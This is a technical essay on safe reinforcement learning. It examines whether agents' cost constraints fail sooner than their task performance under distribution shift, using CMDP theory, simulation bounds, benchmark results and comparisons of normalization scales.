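# Whether safety constraints generalize less reliably than task competence under distribution shift

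## Constrained agents, distribution shift and the question at issue

Safe reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to earn reward while keeping a separately measured cost within a limit. The reward measures how well the agent does its task, and the cost measures harm, such as collisions or falls. Engineers usually train these agents in a simulator and then use them somewhere else. Distribution shift is any difference between the two settings, and learned agents often do worse under it. It is less clear whether their ability to do the task and their ability to stay within the cost limit decline equally. In unfamiliar conditions, an agent might keep doing its task while exceeding the limit, fail at both together, or fail at the task first.

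The answer also matters to AI alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems do what their designers intend, because some of them argue that capabilities carry over to new situations better than good behavior does. They can measure both sides of a similar comparison in an agent trained with an explicit cost function, meaning one that its designers wrote down.

### A delivery robot with a collision limit

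Take a robot that carries lunch orders along city sidewalks. It earns reward for getting to the customer quickly and incurs cost when it hits something. Wu, He and colleagues (2024), in *MetaUrban*, built a simulator of city streets and trained a version of this agent in it, using a model of a delivery robot from the company Coco Robotics. Their robot earns a little reward for each bit of progress along its route and 5 points on arrival. It loses 5 points for leaving the route, and smaller amounts for drifting sideways or steering jerkily. The cost is cruder: one unit for every time step in which the robot collides with anything. (The published reward formula also contains a deduction for crashes, so job and harm are not quite as separate here as in the textbook picture.)

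The formal model of such a problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It has a set of states (where the robot is, how fast it moves, what stands around it) and a set of actions (accelerate, brake, steer). The dynamics $p$ give the probability of each next state after an action, and a distribution $\rho$ gives the starting states. A reward function $r$, a cost function $c$ and a cost limit $d$ complete the model. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of the policy is an episode, here a single delivery. The sum of rewards over an episode is the return and the sum of costs is the cost return, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 that shrinks later terms. In the notation of As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, the problem is

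$$\max_{\pi} J_p(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_p(\pi) \le d,$$

where

$$J_p(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad C_p(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

So $d$ is the highest expected cost return that the agent is allowed to incur. The agent's task competence is how well it does what the reward measures, regardless of cost.

The limit applies to an average. If $d=1$ and we ignore discounting, a robot that scrapes along a wall for 20 time steps on one trip in twenty, and touches nothing on the other nineteen, meets the limit exactly. Stricter constraints also exist. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes CMDP-style expected constraints from hard constraints, which must hold at every time step, and from chance constraints, which cap the probability of a violation. Researchers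 use the word "violation" both for a single unsafe event and for an expected cost return above the limit, so a robot that collides many times can have many violations in the first sense and none in the second.

A common way of enforcing the limit is Lagrangian training, which puts a price $\lambda$ on cost. The algorithm searches for the policy with the highest value of

$$J_p(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C_p(\pi)-d\big)$$

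and adjusts the price as it goes. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the adjustment in one line:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha(\hat C-d)\big),$$

where $\hat C$ is an estimate of the current policy's cost return and $\alpha$ is a step size. If the robot averages 1.4 units of cost per trip against a limit of 1, the price goes up, and squeezing past a stroller to save three seconds stops being worth it. If the average then drops to 0.8, the price comes down and the robot can afford to hurry again. Should more reward always require more cost, the process settles with the policy right at the limit and the price above zero. The constraint is then binding: the policy meets it with no slack. If the policy that is best for reward alone already stays inside the limit, the price sinks to zero and the constraint does no work.

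*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) describes training runs in which the amount of unsafe behavior and the penalty weight on it (the Lagrange multiplier) oscillate throughout, with many intermediate policies over the safety limit. More importantly, the penalty exists only during training. Engineers usually freeze the policy before deployment, so no mechanism then corrects it when collisions become more frequent.

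### Where the new conditions can differ

Distribution shift can affect several parts of the problem. The dynamics change if the robot carries a heavier load or if a wet sidewalk makes braking take longer. The observations can change while the street stays the same, as when dirt covers the camera. (The CMDP above lets the policy read the state directly, whereas a real robot has only its sensors.) The starting states change if the operator opens a depot on a busier corner. The task itself can change, with a new kind of errand or new things that the robot must not touch. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) formalizes this variety by giving every task its own starting states, dynamics, reward and constraint.

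Length of use can also change. A robot trained on 400-meter trips that now drives two kilometers has more time to accumulate cost, and it may reach states that the training episodes ended too early to contain. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this kind of shift along with a shift in dynamics. They trained each policy to recommend insulin doses and meals to a single simulated diabetes patient, then tested it on patients with different metabolisms and lengthened the episodes from one day to seven.

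Many tests change several things at once, so when an agent does worse, it is hard to say which change was responsible. The hardest scenes of Wu and colleagues combine a sidewalk layout absent from the robot's training with new objects and pedestrian paths. *SidewalkBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compares navigation models on computer-generated streets and on scans of real ones, and lists terrain, camera images, layout and obstacles as possible sources of the differences in results.

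A proof that a policy meets its limit is a proof about one environment. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) spells out why: the expectations in the constrained problem run over trajectories, and the probability of a trajectory depends on the starting states, the policy and the dynamics together. Keep the policy, replace the simulated dynamics $\hat p$ with the real dynamics $p^*$, and the expected cost return becomes a different number. As and colleagues derive a bound on how much higher it can be. For a single simulator the bound reduces to

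$$C_{p^*}(\pi)\ \le\ C_{\hat p}(\pi)+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_W(\hat p,p^*)(s,a)\big].$$

Here $D_W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulator's prediction of the next state and the real distribution of next states. The average is over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. $L_C$ measures how sharply expected future cost can change from one state to a nearby one. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ accounts for errors that build up over time, and it equals 99 when $\gamma=0.99$. If $L_C$ is also 1, the bound allows almost one unit of extra cost for an average mismatch of 0.01 per step. The real cost may well be lower than the bound, but a policy that is exactly at its cost limit in simulation will exceed that limit if the real cost is even slightly higher than the simulated cost.

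A popular precaution is domain randomization, or training across many randomly varied versions of the simulator. As and colleagues point out that this does not restore the guarantee, because the limit then holds only on average across the versions, and the real system may be worse than average.

The same derivation, with reward in place of cost, bounds how far the return can fall. The mathematics so far explains why a safety guarantee can fail under shift, but it gives no reason to expect task performance to hold up better. Some of the apparent asymmetry arises because the CMDP sets an upper limit on cost but no lower limit on reward, so only the cost side has a constraint that can be violated.

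### Four outcomes

To treat the two sides alike, someone has to choose a floor for the task as well, for instance nine tenths of the success rate in familiar conditions. Four outcomes are then possible in new conditions:

- Both hold. The robot delivers lunch and stays within its collision limit.
- Only safety fails. The robot still arrives on time and hits people on the way.
- Only the task fails. The robot stops at an unfamiliar curb and harms nobody.
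- Both fail. The robot skids on ice into a bench and never arrives.

The results of Wu and colleagues illustrate these categories. They trained agents in 12,800 scenes, then tested them in 1,000 fresh scenes of the same kind and 100 scenes of the new kind. PPO is a standard learning algorithm with no cost limit, PPO-Lag adds the Lagrangian penalty with a cost limit of 1, and PPO-ET ends a training episode once the cost passes a set value.

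| Agent | Obstacles | Success, familiar → new scenes | Mean cost, familiar → new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | static | 66% → 49% | 0.51 → 0.78 |
| PPO-Lag | static | 60% → 60% | 0.41 → 0.53 |
| PPO-ET | static | 57% → 53% | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| PPO | moving | 34% → 24% | 0.66 → 0.51 |
| PPO-Lag | moving | 17% → 8% | 0.33 → 0.50 |
| PPO-ET | moving | 5% → 2% | 0.26 → 0.62 |

Cost rose in five of the six rows, but no average reached 1. Among static obstacles, PPO-Lag kept its success rate while its cost rose by about 30%. The cost stayed under the limit, so this result counts as "both hold". Among pedestrians and other moving agents, its success rate fell by half and its cost rose by half. Its cost still stayed under the limit, so this result counts as "only the task fails", even though safety got worse. Plain PPO succeeded less often among moving agents but also had fewer collisions, perhaps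 because a robot that travels less far meets fewer people.

There were only 100 new scenes, so a success rate of 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points if each scene counts as one trial. The limit also seems to have been loose, because plain PPO, which had no limit, averaged 0.51 and 0.66 in familiar scenes. A limit of 1 was therefore unlikely to be binding by the end of training, which makes the table weak evidence about agents that training has pushed right up to their limit.

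As and colleagues report much worse transfer from simulation to hardware. Their policies trained with plain domain randomization met the safety limit in simulation but broke it by a wide margin on two physical robots. On a remote-controlled race car, the car also often overshot its target, so both safety and task performance seem to have failed. On a four-legged Unitree Go1, the return dropped from its simulated level by about as much as under SPiDR, their more cautious method. SPiDR stayed within the limit and completed every trial without a fall. The Go1 with plain domain randomization therefore comes closest to the outcome in which only safety fails.

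### The exact question

Every outcome can occur, so the dispute is about how often and how early each one does. Suppose an agent keeps its expected cost return within the limit $d$ and does its task competently in training conditions, and is then exposed to a shift of growing size. Let $\delta_C$ be the smallest shift at which its expected cost return exceeds $d$, and $\delta_J$ the smallest shift at which its task competence drops below the chosen floor. Safety constraints generalize less reliably than task competence if $\delta_C<\delta_J$ for most agents and for most of the shifts they are likely to meet. If this is true, a study that tests only one size of shift should find "only safety fails" more often than "only the task fails". Cases in which both hold or both fail don't favor either side, though testing smaller or larger shifts might show which fails first.

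This claim is stronger than the claim that safety gets worse under shift, for which Kwon and colleagues have good evidence, at least in simulation. For seven of their eight algorithms, the share of time that patients spent with blood glucose in the healthy range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points between the training patient and unseen patients, and an index of clinical risk rose by 1.6 to 2.8 points from a starting level between 3 and 5. (The eighth algorithm was already very poor on its training patient and improved slightly.) They call the difference in a safety measure between training conditions and shifted ones the safety generalization gap. But keeping glucose in range is both the goal of the treatment and the condition for its safety, and the risk index is calculated from the same glucose readings as time in range. The gap therefore shows that patients would be worse off, but not whether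 the agents' safety declined sooner than their task performance. Testing that would require a measure of the task that could stay high while patients came to harm.

The delivery robot is easier in this respect, because arriving and colliding are different events, but the choice of safety measure still matters. Liu and colleagues count collisions, departures from the sidewalk and freezing separately. Their nine models are not constrained agents of the CMDP kind. The best of them failed 0.68 times per 100 meters on generated streets, which Liu and colleagues convert to 13.6 human takeovers on a typical two-kilometer food delivery. On scans of real streets, most models collided more often than on generated ones but left the sidewalk less often, so the choice of measure can determine whether safety appears to decline or improve.

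To tell whether a safety constraint generalizes less reliably than task competence, we need to compare how much each changes between familiar and new conditions. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026) reports outdoor trials in which a wheeled robot reached its goal at a rate of 0.90 and avoided pedestrians at a rate of 0.76. A competing model's rates were 0.70 and 0.29. These outdoor rates alone don't show whether pedestrian avoidance declined more than goal-reaching in the move to real streets. We would also need both rates from familiar conditions, since the competing model may have been just as bad at avoiding people there.

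## How to compare a loss of reward with a rise in cost

A robot's return might be measured in meters of progress and its cost in collisions. The claim that its safety degraded more than its task performance is meaningless until both changes are on one scale, and neither has a natural unit. Multiplying every recorded reward by ten makes the drop in return ten times as large without changing how the robot drives.

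A loss of reward and a rise in cost can be compared on several scales, which give different results. In an invented example, an agent's average return falls from 100 in training conditions to 90 in new ones, while its average cost return rises from 20 to 30 against a limit of 25. A random policy earns 60, the best known policy earns 110, and an agent trained with no limit incurs a cost of 120. The agent's returns follow a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 5 across episodes. In training conditions, 80 of every 100 episodes incur no cost and the other 20 incur a cost of 100 each. In the new conditions, 20 in 100 episodes still incur a cost, but it is now 150 each. The engineers want a return of at least 90, and the Lagrange multiplier (the weight that the training algorithm gives to cost) ended at 0.5.

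| Scale | Loss on the task | Loss of safety | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative change | 10% | 50% | Safety |
| Share of attainable range | 20 points | 8.3 points | Task |
| Range for return, limit for cost | 0.2 | 0.4 | Safety |
| Standard deviations across episodes | 2 | 0.25 | Task |
| Averages against thresholds | 90, meets the floor | 30, breaks the limit | Safety |
| Share of episodes that pass | 98% → 50% | 80% → 80% | Task |
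| Multiplier of 0.5 | 10 units of reward | 5 units of reward | Task |

The agent behaves identically in every row.

### Percentages and ranges

Write $J$ and $C$ for the average return and cost return in training conditions, and $J'$ and $C'$ for the same averages in new ones. Relative change compares

$$\frac{J-J'}{|J|}\quad\text{with}\quad\frac{C'-C}{C}.$$

A percentage change is meaningful only if the quantity has a meaningful zero. Zero cost means no harm, but the zero point of a return usually depends on arbitrary choices in the reward function. If the invented agent received an extra 100 per episode whatever it did, its return would fall from 200 to 190, a loss of 5% instead of 10%. Returns can also be negative. *SB-TRPO* (2025) points out that this can happen in the goal-reaching tasks of *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a suite of simulated robot tasks that many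 later papers use, if an agent moves away from the goal. A return that goes from 2 to −3 has dropped by 250%, but that percentage is uninformative.

Percentage increases in cost tend to exaggerate the loss of safety in the agents that were safest to begin with. An agent whose average cost rises from 0.1 to 0.4 has a 300% increase but may still be the safest agent anyone has trained.

The range scale divides each change by the distance between a bad and a good reference value:

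$$\frac{J-J'}{J_{\max}-J_{\min}}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{C'-C}{C_{\max}-C_{\min}}.$$

For the invented agent these are 10/50 and 10/120, taking zero as the lowest cost. Free bonuses and changes of unit no longer affect the comparison, but the reference values do. The cost of 120 comes from an agent with no cost limit, and the more recklessly that agent behaves, the smaller every loss of safety looks. If its cost had been only 40, the loss of safety would be 25 points, which would exceed the 20-point loss of reward and reverse the result. Real reference agents can be very reckless. In the velocity tasks of Ji and colleagues, where a simulated robot earns more reward by running faster but incurs cost above a speed limit, the cost of unconstrained PPO averaged about 30 times the cost limit. On that range, an agent whose cost rose from the limit to double the limit would lose only about three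 points.

The source of the reference values also matters. As and colleagues normalize the return against the best performance in the test environment, not the training one, which helps distinguish a bad policy from a hard environment. If ice slows every robot and the best possible return on ice is 92, the invented agent's 90 is nearly perfect, even though it is 10 lower than before. The same applies to cost, since on some icy sidewalks it may be impossible for any policy to keep cost below 25.

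### Limits, spreads and pass rates

Dividing cost by its limit gives $C/d$, which rises from 0.8 to 1.2 for the invented agent. This ratio is easy to read because any value above 1 means the cost exceeds the limit. It measures the decline in safety less well, because the size of the change depends on how strict a limit the designers set. If cost rises by 10 units, $C/d$ rises by 0.4 when $d=25$, by 1 when $d=10$, and by 2 when $d=5$. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses limits of 10 and 5, depending on the simulator.

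The return has no limit to divide by, so it has to go on some other scale. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which covers agents that learn from recorded data instead of by acting, defines

$$R_{\text{norm}}=100\cdot\frac{R_\pi-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}},\qquad C_{\text{norm}}=\frac{C_\pi+\epsilon}{\kappa+\epsilon}.$$

Here $R_\pi$ and $C_\pi$ are the policy's return and cost return, $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns observed for the task, $\kappa$ is the cost limit, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The paper defines the two measures differently "to better distinguish the results". That is fine for ranking algorithms, but the measures have very different ranges. In the results, which leave out the factor of 100, most returns lie between 0 and 1, while costs can be much higher. For example,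 one algorithm on a simulated running task has a return of 1.05 and a cost of 18.21. Anyone who compares changes in the two measures will therefore often find that safety changed more.

Another option is to ask how large each change is next to ordinary variation, by dividing it by the standard deviation across episodes:

$$\frac{J-J'}{\sigma_J}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{C'-C}{\sigma_C}.$$

This usually makes the loss of safety look small. Harm often comes in a few episodes with very high cost, which make $\sigma_C$ large compared with a rise in average cost. The invented agent's costs, for example, have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 40. The spread can also differ greatly between algorithms on the same task. *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for safe reinforcement learning, reports a cost spread of 9 for one unconstrained algorithm and 323 for another on a task with a running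 humanoid. Ten extra units of cost would be more than one spread for the first and about 3% of a spread for the second. An agent that never incurred any cost in training has a spread of zero, so the scale is undefined for it.

Pass rates look fairer, because they put both sides in the same unit. With a floor $f$ for the return, they are

$$P(\text{return}\ge f)\quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{cost return}\le d),$$

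taken over single episodes. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) does something like this on the safety side, counting how many of 100 test episodes had more than 10% dangerous actions. The drawback is that a pass rate ignores how badly an episode fails. The invented agent's bad episodes became half again as costly, and its pass rate stayed at 80%. Had the extra cost come from ten more bad episodes at the old cost of 100 each, the average would also have been 30, but the pass rate would have fallen to 70%.

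Applying the thresholds to averages gives the opposite result for the same agent. Its average cost exceeds the limit, but its average return of 90 just meets the floor, even though half of its episodes now fall below it. Neither version is wrong, but the CMDP limit applies to an expected cost return, so only the version with averages tests the constraint the agent learned to meet.

### The multiplier as an exchange rate

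The remaining candidate converts cost into reward directly, comparing $J-J'$ with $\lambda(C'-C)$. There is a real argument for it. Let $J^*(d)$ be the highest return that any policy can reach within the limit $d$. Where this function is smooth, the multiplier at the optimum is its slope:

$$\lambda^*=\frac{dJ^*}{dd}.$$

A multiplier of 0.5 therefore means that one more unit of permitted cost would have allowed about half a unit more return. At that rate, the invented agent's 10 extra units of cost are equivalent to 5 units of reward, which is less than the 10 it lost. If the multiplier were above 1, the rise in cost would outweigh the loss of reward. The choice of units doesn't affect the comparison, because multiplying all rewards by ten also multiplies the multiplier by ten.

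Still, the multiplier is a poor measure of harm. At the optimum, $\lambda(C-d)$ must be zero, so an agent with a cost of 20 and a limit of 25 should have a multiplier of zero. The invented agent's multiplier was 0.5, so its training must not have settled, which is common because these multipliers oscillate so much. If training had settled, even a hundredfold rise in cost afterward would count for nothing. The multiplier is also a slope that describes small changes near the limit, but a shift in conditions can cause large ones.

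More fundamentally, the multiplier measures how much reward the agent gives up to stay within the limit, which has little to do with how bad the harm is. On a wide, empty sidewalk, a delivery robot can avoid people without losing any time, so the multiplier will be close to zero, even though hitting someone there is no less serious than hitting someone in a crowd.

### Success rates and their complements

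Suppose a robot reaches its destination on 90% of trips in familiar conditions and 80% in new ones, while its collision rate rises from 10% to 20% of trips. Both rates change by ten percentage points, but in relative terms successful trips fall by 11% and collisions rise by 100%. If we instead count trips that miss the destination and trips without a collision, task failures double and collision-free trips fall by 11%.

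If a success rate falls from $p$ to $p-\delta$, it falls by $\delta/p$ in relative terms and the failure rate rises by $\delta/(1-p)$. These relative changes are equal in size only at $p=0.5$. At $p=0.99$, the relative change in failures is 99 times the relative change in successes. Researchers often report an agent's success rate on its task but its failure rate on safety, so relative changes will show a larger loss of safety even when task success and safety fell equally. For one algorithm in the diabetes simulations of Kwon and colleagues, for example, time with glucose in the healthy range fell by 12%, so time outside it rose by 83%.

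Percentage points avoid this problem but can make a large relative increase in a low rate look small. A collision rate that goes from 0.1% to 1% has increased tenfold, but it has risen by only 0.9 points, less than the 5-point fall when deliveries go from 60% to 55%. The change in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, is a reasonable compromise. It is the same size for a rate and its complement (0.81 for both the deliveries and the collisions in the earlier example), and it still reflects large multiples at very low rates. It is undefined when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, which happens often in small tests.

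### A limit on one side only

Because a CMDP has a cost limit but no minimum return, published tables tend to mark only one kind of failure. Ji and colleagues print costs above the limit in gray, and *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* does the same with agents that exceed their limit. Neither marks agents that fail at the task. When a simulated car had to press buttons, PPO-Lag had 47% of the permitted cost but only 1% of unconstrained PPO's return, and it still appears among the compliant results.

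*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first checks whether each method meets the cost limit and then compares returns among those that do. This order is sensible for choosing an agent to deploy, since a high return doesn't make up for breaking the limit. It is much less suitable for finding out whether return or compliance with the limit degrades first, because it excludes an agent that slightly exceeds the limit but only gives a low score to one that meets the limit and has lost most of its return.

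Adding a floor for the return doesn't fully solve the problem, because the two margins may be unequal. The invented agent starts 5 units below its cost limit and 10 units above its reward floor. If a growing shift reduced return by one unit for every unit of cost it added, the agent would reach its cost limit when its return had fallen only halfway to the floor. With a floor of 95, it would reach both thresholds at the same time. When the cost constraint is binding, the agent has no margin on that side and any rise in cost is a violation, but hardly anyone would set the floor at exactly the return the agent had in training. A finding that safety fails first may therefore reflect only where the engineers set the two thresholds.

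### When equal costs are not equal harms

All of these scales depend on the cost figure being a good measure of harm. If a designer assigns a cost of 1 to a scrape and 10 to a death, ten scrapes count as being as bad as one death. Few people would choose that deliberately, but a simple cost function can accidentally weigh harms even less sensibly. Wu and colleagues' delivery robot incurs a cost of 1 for each time step in which it touches something, so it could incur 10 for leaning against a bench for ten steps but only 1 for knocking over a child and driving on.

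Counting harmless contacts, damage and injuries separately is better than combining them into one weighted cost, because readers can apply their own weights. If a death had a million times the weight of a scrape, the average cost would depend almost entirely on events too rare to show up in a few hundred test episodes. The return can also hide differences in severity. A loss of 10% could mean that every delivery is a little late or that one in ten never arrives.

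Some common summaries discard the worst cases. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports interquartile means, which average only the middle half of the results, across environments and training runs. The interquartile mean of the invented agent's episode costs would be zero both before and after the shift. OmniSafe's *Case Study* sensibly judges safety by the largest violation and by how often the cost stays below the limit, but its plots leave out points more than three standard deviations from the mean. Suppose every episode has a cost of either zero or some fixed amount, and a share $q$ of them are harmful. The harmful episodes then lie $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ standard deviations above the mean, which is more than 3 whenever $q$ is below one in ten. If an agent did harm in one episode in twenty, the filter would remove every harmful episode.

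### What published benchmarks divide by

Ji and colleagues divide the return by that of unconstrained PPO and the cost by a limit of 25. PPO's return can be tiny. On one task in which a simple robot pushes a box, a constrained algorithm has a normalized return of 5.30, presumably because PPO had learned very little there. They also compare relative changes, reporting that PPO-Lag reduced cost by 98% in the velocity tasks while losing 45% of the reward. To compare their implementations of four algorithms with other people's, they divide the average normalized return by the average normalized cost. The invented agent would lose 40% of its score by this measure. So would an agent whose return fell by 40% with no change in cost, so the ratio doesn't distinguish between them.

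*GUARD* (2023), another suite of simulated robots, sets its target cost to zero, so it can't divide by the limit. Instead, it divides both return and cost by those of TRPO, an algorithm with no cost limit. *GUARD* caps the normalized return at 1 but doesn't cap the cost, so an agent whose return fell from 1.3 times TRPO's to exactly TRPO's would show no loss, while any rise in cost would show in full. Where normalized returns are negative, *GUARD* also shifts them all above zero, which changes every percentage calculated from them.

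Averaging across limits can hide violations. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* trains each algorithm under three different limits and averages the results. An algorithm with normalized costs of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.7 would average 0.9 and count as safe, even though it exceeded one limit by 70%. These benchmarks exist mainly to rank algorithms within one set of conditions, and most of their choices do little harm for that purpose.

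### A minimum reporting standard

Every scale needs a reference point that somebody has to choose, so it would be a mistake to make one of them compulsory. A study that claims to compare the two losses should instead publish enough for readers to apply whichever scale they prefer:

- The average return and cost return in both training and new conditions, without normalization, together with the cost limit and the variation across training runs. These figures cost nothing to print, and most of the other calculations start from them. They should come with the number and length of episodes and the rule for ending them. *OmniSafe* notes that some of its algorithms have a cost of exactly 25.00 because they stop the episode at that point, so the figure can't show how much harm would have followed.
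- Reference values from both sets of conditions: the return of a random policy, the return and cost of an agent trained without a limit, and those of an agent trained under the limit in the new conditions. Only the last of these shows how much of the decline was avoidable. It may be out of reach on physical robots, and the study should then admit that it can't separate a bad policy from a hard environment.
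- A floor for the return, chosen before the test, and the agent's distance from both thresholds at the start. Otherwise nobody can tell whether safety failed first because it was more fragile or because its threshold was closer.
- A count of episodes in which both sides passed, only safety failed, only the task failed, or both failed. Separate pass rates don't contain this information. If 80% of episodes are safe and 50% succeed, the share that does both could be anywhere from 30% to 50%.
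- Harmful events by severity, including the worst episodes.

Anyone who writes that safety degraded more should name the scale and check whether another scale reverses the result. For the invented agent, a fair summary would be that it lost a fifth of the attainable range of return and that its average cost rose from below the limit to 20% above it. When return and cost both change only slightly, probably few studies will get the same answer on every scale, and the question may have no good answer. But if an agent's return stays level while its average cost triples and many more of its episodes break the limit, nearly all of these scales agree.

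## What probability theory says about rare violations and expected return

Probability theory gives some reasons to expect safety to degrade faster than task performance, but each depends on conditions that may not hold. The standard theorem about changed dynamics applies to reward and cost in the same way, so it doesn't provide such a reason.

### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, studied agents that plan with an imperfect model of their environment. They proved that if every transition probability and expected reward in the model is close enough to the truth, the model predicts the return of any policy to within a chosen tolerance. This result is called the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it in a form that is easier to calculate with. Suppose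 rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$ and only the dynamics change, from $\hat p$ to $p^*$. For each state and action, add up the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities of every next state, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest such total. Half of $\varepsilon$ is then the largest share of probability that moves from some next states to others in a single step. For any policy $\pi$,

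$$|J_{p^*}(\pi)-J_{\hat p}(\pi)|\ \le\ \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,r_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof, like that of the Wasserstein bound, works equally well for rewards and costs. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states the lemma with a general maximum reward, and putting a maximum cost $c_{\max}$ in its place gives

$$|C_{p^*}(\pi)-C_{\hat p}(\pi)|\ \le\ \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,c_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

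If the two maxima are equal, so are the bounds. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses a version of the cost bound that averages the mismatch over the states the policy visits in simulation and adds a term for different starting states.

Equal bounds on the changes in return and cost return can still represent very different percentages. If $\gamma=0.99$, both maxima are 1, and new conditions move one ten-thousandth of the probability at each step, the lemma bounds the change in each at 0.99. A change of that size would be about 2% of a return of 50, but it could nearly double a cost return of 1. The percentages differ because this agent earns reward on many steps and incurs cost on few.

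The worst cases for reward and cost are symmetric too. Lobel and Parr show that the usual bound on the change in return is too loose for large shifts. If 1% of the probability moves at each step, the usual bound is 99 out of a possible 100, while their exact bound is 49.75. To prove that no smaller bound is possible, they use an agent that earns a reward of 1 in every step. In the altered version, each step has a 1% chance of dropping the agent into a state where it never earns anything again. The equivalent example for cost is an agent that does no harm until it drops into a state where it incurs a cost of 1 in every step, forever. Its cost return rises by the same 49.75.

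A particular shift can still affect one side more than the other. Jamieson, in lecture slides for a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning, gives the lemma as an exact identity:

$$Q^\pi-\hat Q^\pi=\gamma\,(I-\gamma\hat P^\pi)^{-1}(P-\hat P)\,V^\pi.$$

Here $Q^\pi$ is the expected return after each possible first action, $V^\pi$ is the expected return from each state, and hats mark the model's versions. The term $(P-\hat P)V^\pi$ is the value gained or lost because the next-state probabilities differ from the model's, and the inverse matrix adds up these errors over the rest of the episode. For cost, the probabilities are the same but $V^\pi$ is the expected future cost. Suppose a wet sidewalk makes a delivery robot drift toward the side where people walk, and it travels equally fast on both sides. Expected cost then changes while expected reward doesn't. If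 the robot instead drifts into mud where nobody walks, expected reward changes while expected cost doesn't.

The proof by Kearns and Singh splits transitions into common and rare ones. For common transitions, a small absolute error in probability is also a small relative error. For rare ones, the proof bounds only their total contribution to the return, so their relative error can be large. An error of 0.001 raises a probability of 0.5 only to 0.501, but it raises 0.0001 to 0.0011, which is 11 times as large. If that rare transition is a collision, collisions can become 11 times as frequent while the lemma's assumptions still hold.

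### Why the tail moves more than the average

In a simple example, each episode has one random disturbance $Z$, such as a gust of wind, which follows a standard normal distribution in training. The agent's reward is $100-2Z$, and a violation (here a single unsafe event) occurs if $Z$ exceeds 3. New conditions then raise the mean of $Z$ by 0.5.

Expected reward falls from 100 to 99, or by 1%. The probability of a violation rises from 0.00135 to 0.0062, a factor of 4.6. If the violation threshold were 4, the factor would be 7.3. The rarer the violation, the larger the factor but the smaller the absolute increase:

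| Violation if $Z$ exceeds | Before | After | Factor | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69% | 1.4 | 19 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 1.9 | 15 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.621% | 4.6 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.023% | 7.3 | 0.02 |

The factor grows because the shift multiplies the likelihood of a disturbance $z$ by $e^{0.5z-0.125}$, which is close to 1 for ordinary disturbances but about 4 at $z=3$ and 6.5 at $z=4$. Expected reward depends mostly on ordinary disturbances, while the violation probability depends only on extreme ones.

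Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, say that relative errors usually matter more than absolute ones for rare events. Here, that depends on how many deliveries an operator runs. With the threshold at 3, the violation rate rises by less than half a percentage point, which an operator who runs a hundred deliveries may never notice. An operator who runs a million would expect about 6,200 violations instead of 1,350.

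Some changes raise the violation probability without affecting expected reward. If the mean of $Z$ stays at zero but its standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.2, the violation probability again rises by a factor of 4.6, while expected reward stays at exactly 100. If the mean is instead equally likely to move up or down by 0.5, the two changes in reward cancel out, but the violation probability averages 2.4 times its old value because the upward shift adds more violations than the downward shift prevents.

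The example favors the claim that safety fails first, partly because it measures the task by average reward and safety by the frequency of rare events. If the task instead counts as failed when the reward drops below 94, which also happens when $Z$ exceeds 3, task failures become 4.6 times as frequent too. Similarly, the failure rate of a robot that completes 99.9% of its deliveries could multiply just as its collision rate does.

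Whether the safety constraint or the task fails first also depends on how sensitive the reward is to the shift. Suppose each violation has a cost of 1, the limit on expected cost is 0.01, and the expected reward must be at least 90. The agent then exceeds its cost limit once the mean of $Z$ has moved by 0.67, but its expected reward falls to 90 only when the mean has moved by 5. If the reward were $100-20Z$, it would reach that floor at a shift of 0.5, and the task would fail first. At the original shift of 0.5, the violation probability has risen by a factor of 4.6 but, at 0.0062, is still within the limit.

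Violations must also be rare for a shift to multiply their probability by a large factor. A violation that already occurs in half of all episodes can at most double in frequency. The distribution must have a light tail as well, meaning that extreme values become unlikely very quickly. Suppose instead that a disturbance exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for $x\ge1$. A threshold of about 9 then gives the same violation probability of 0.00135, but a shift of 0.5 raises it by only 19%.

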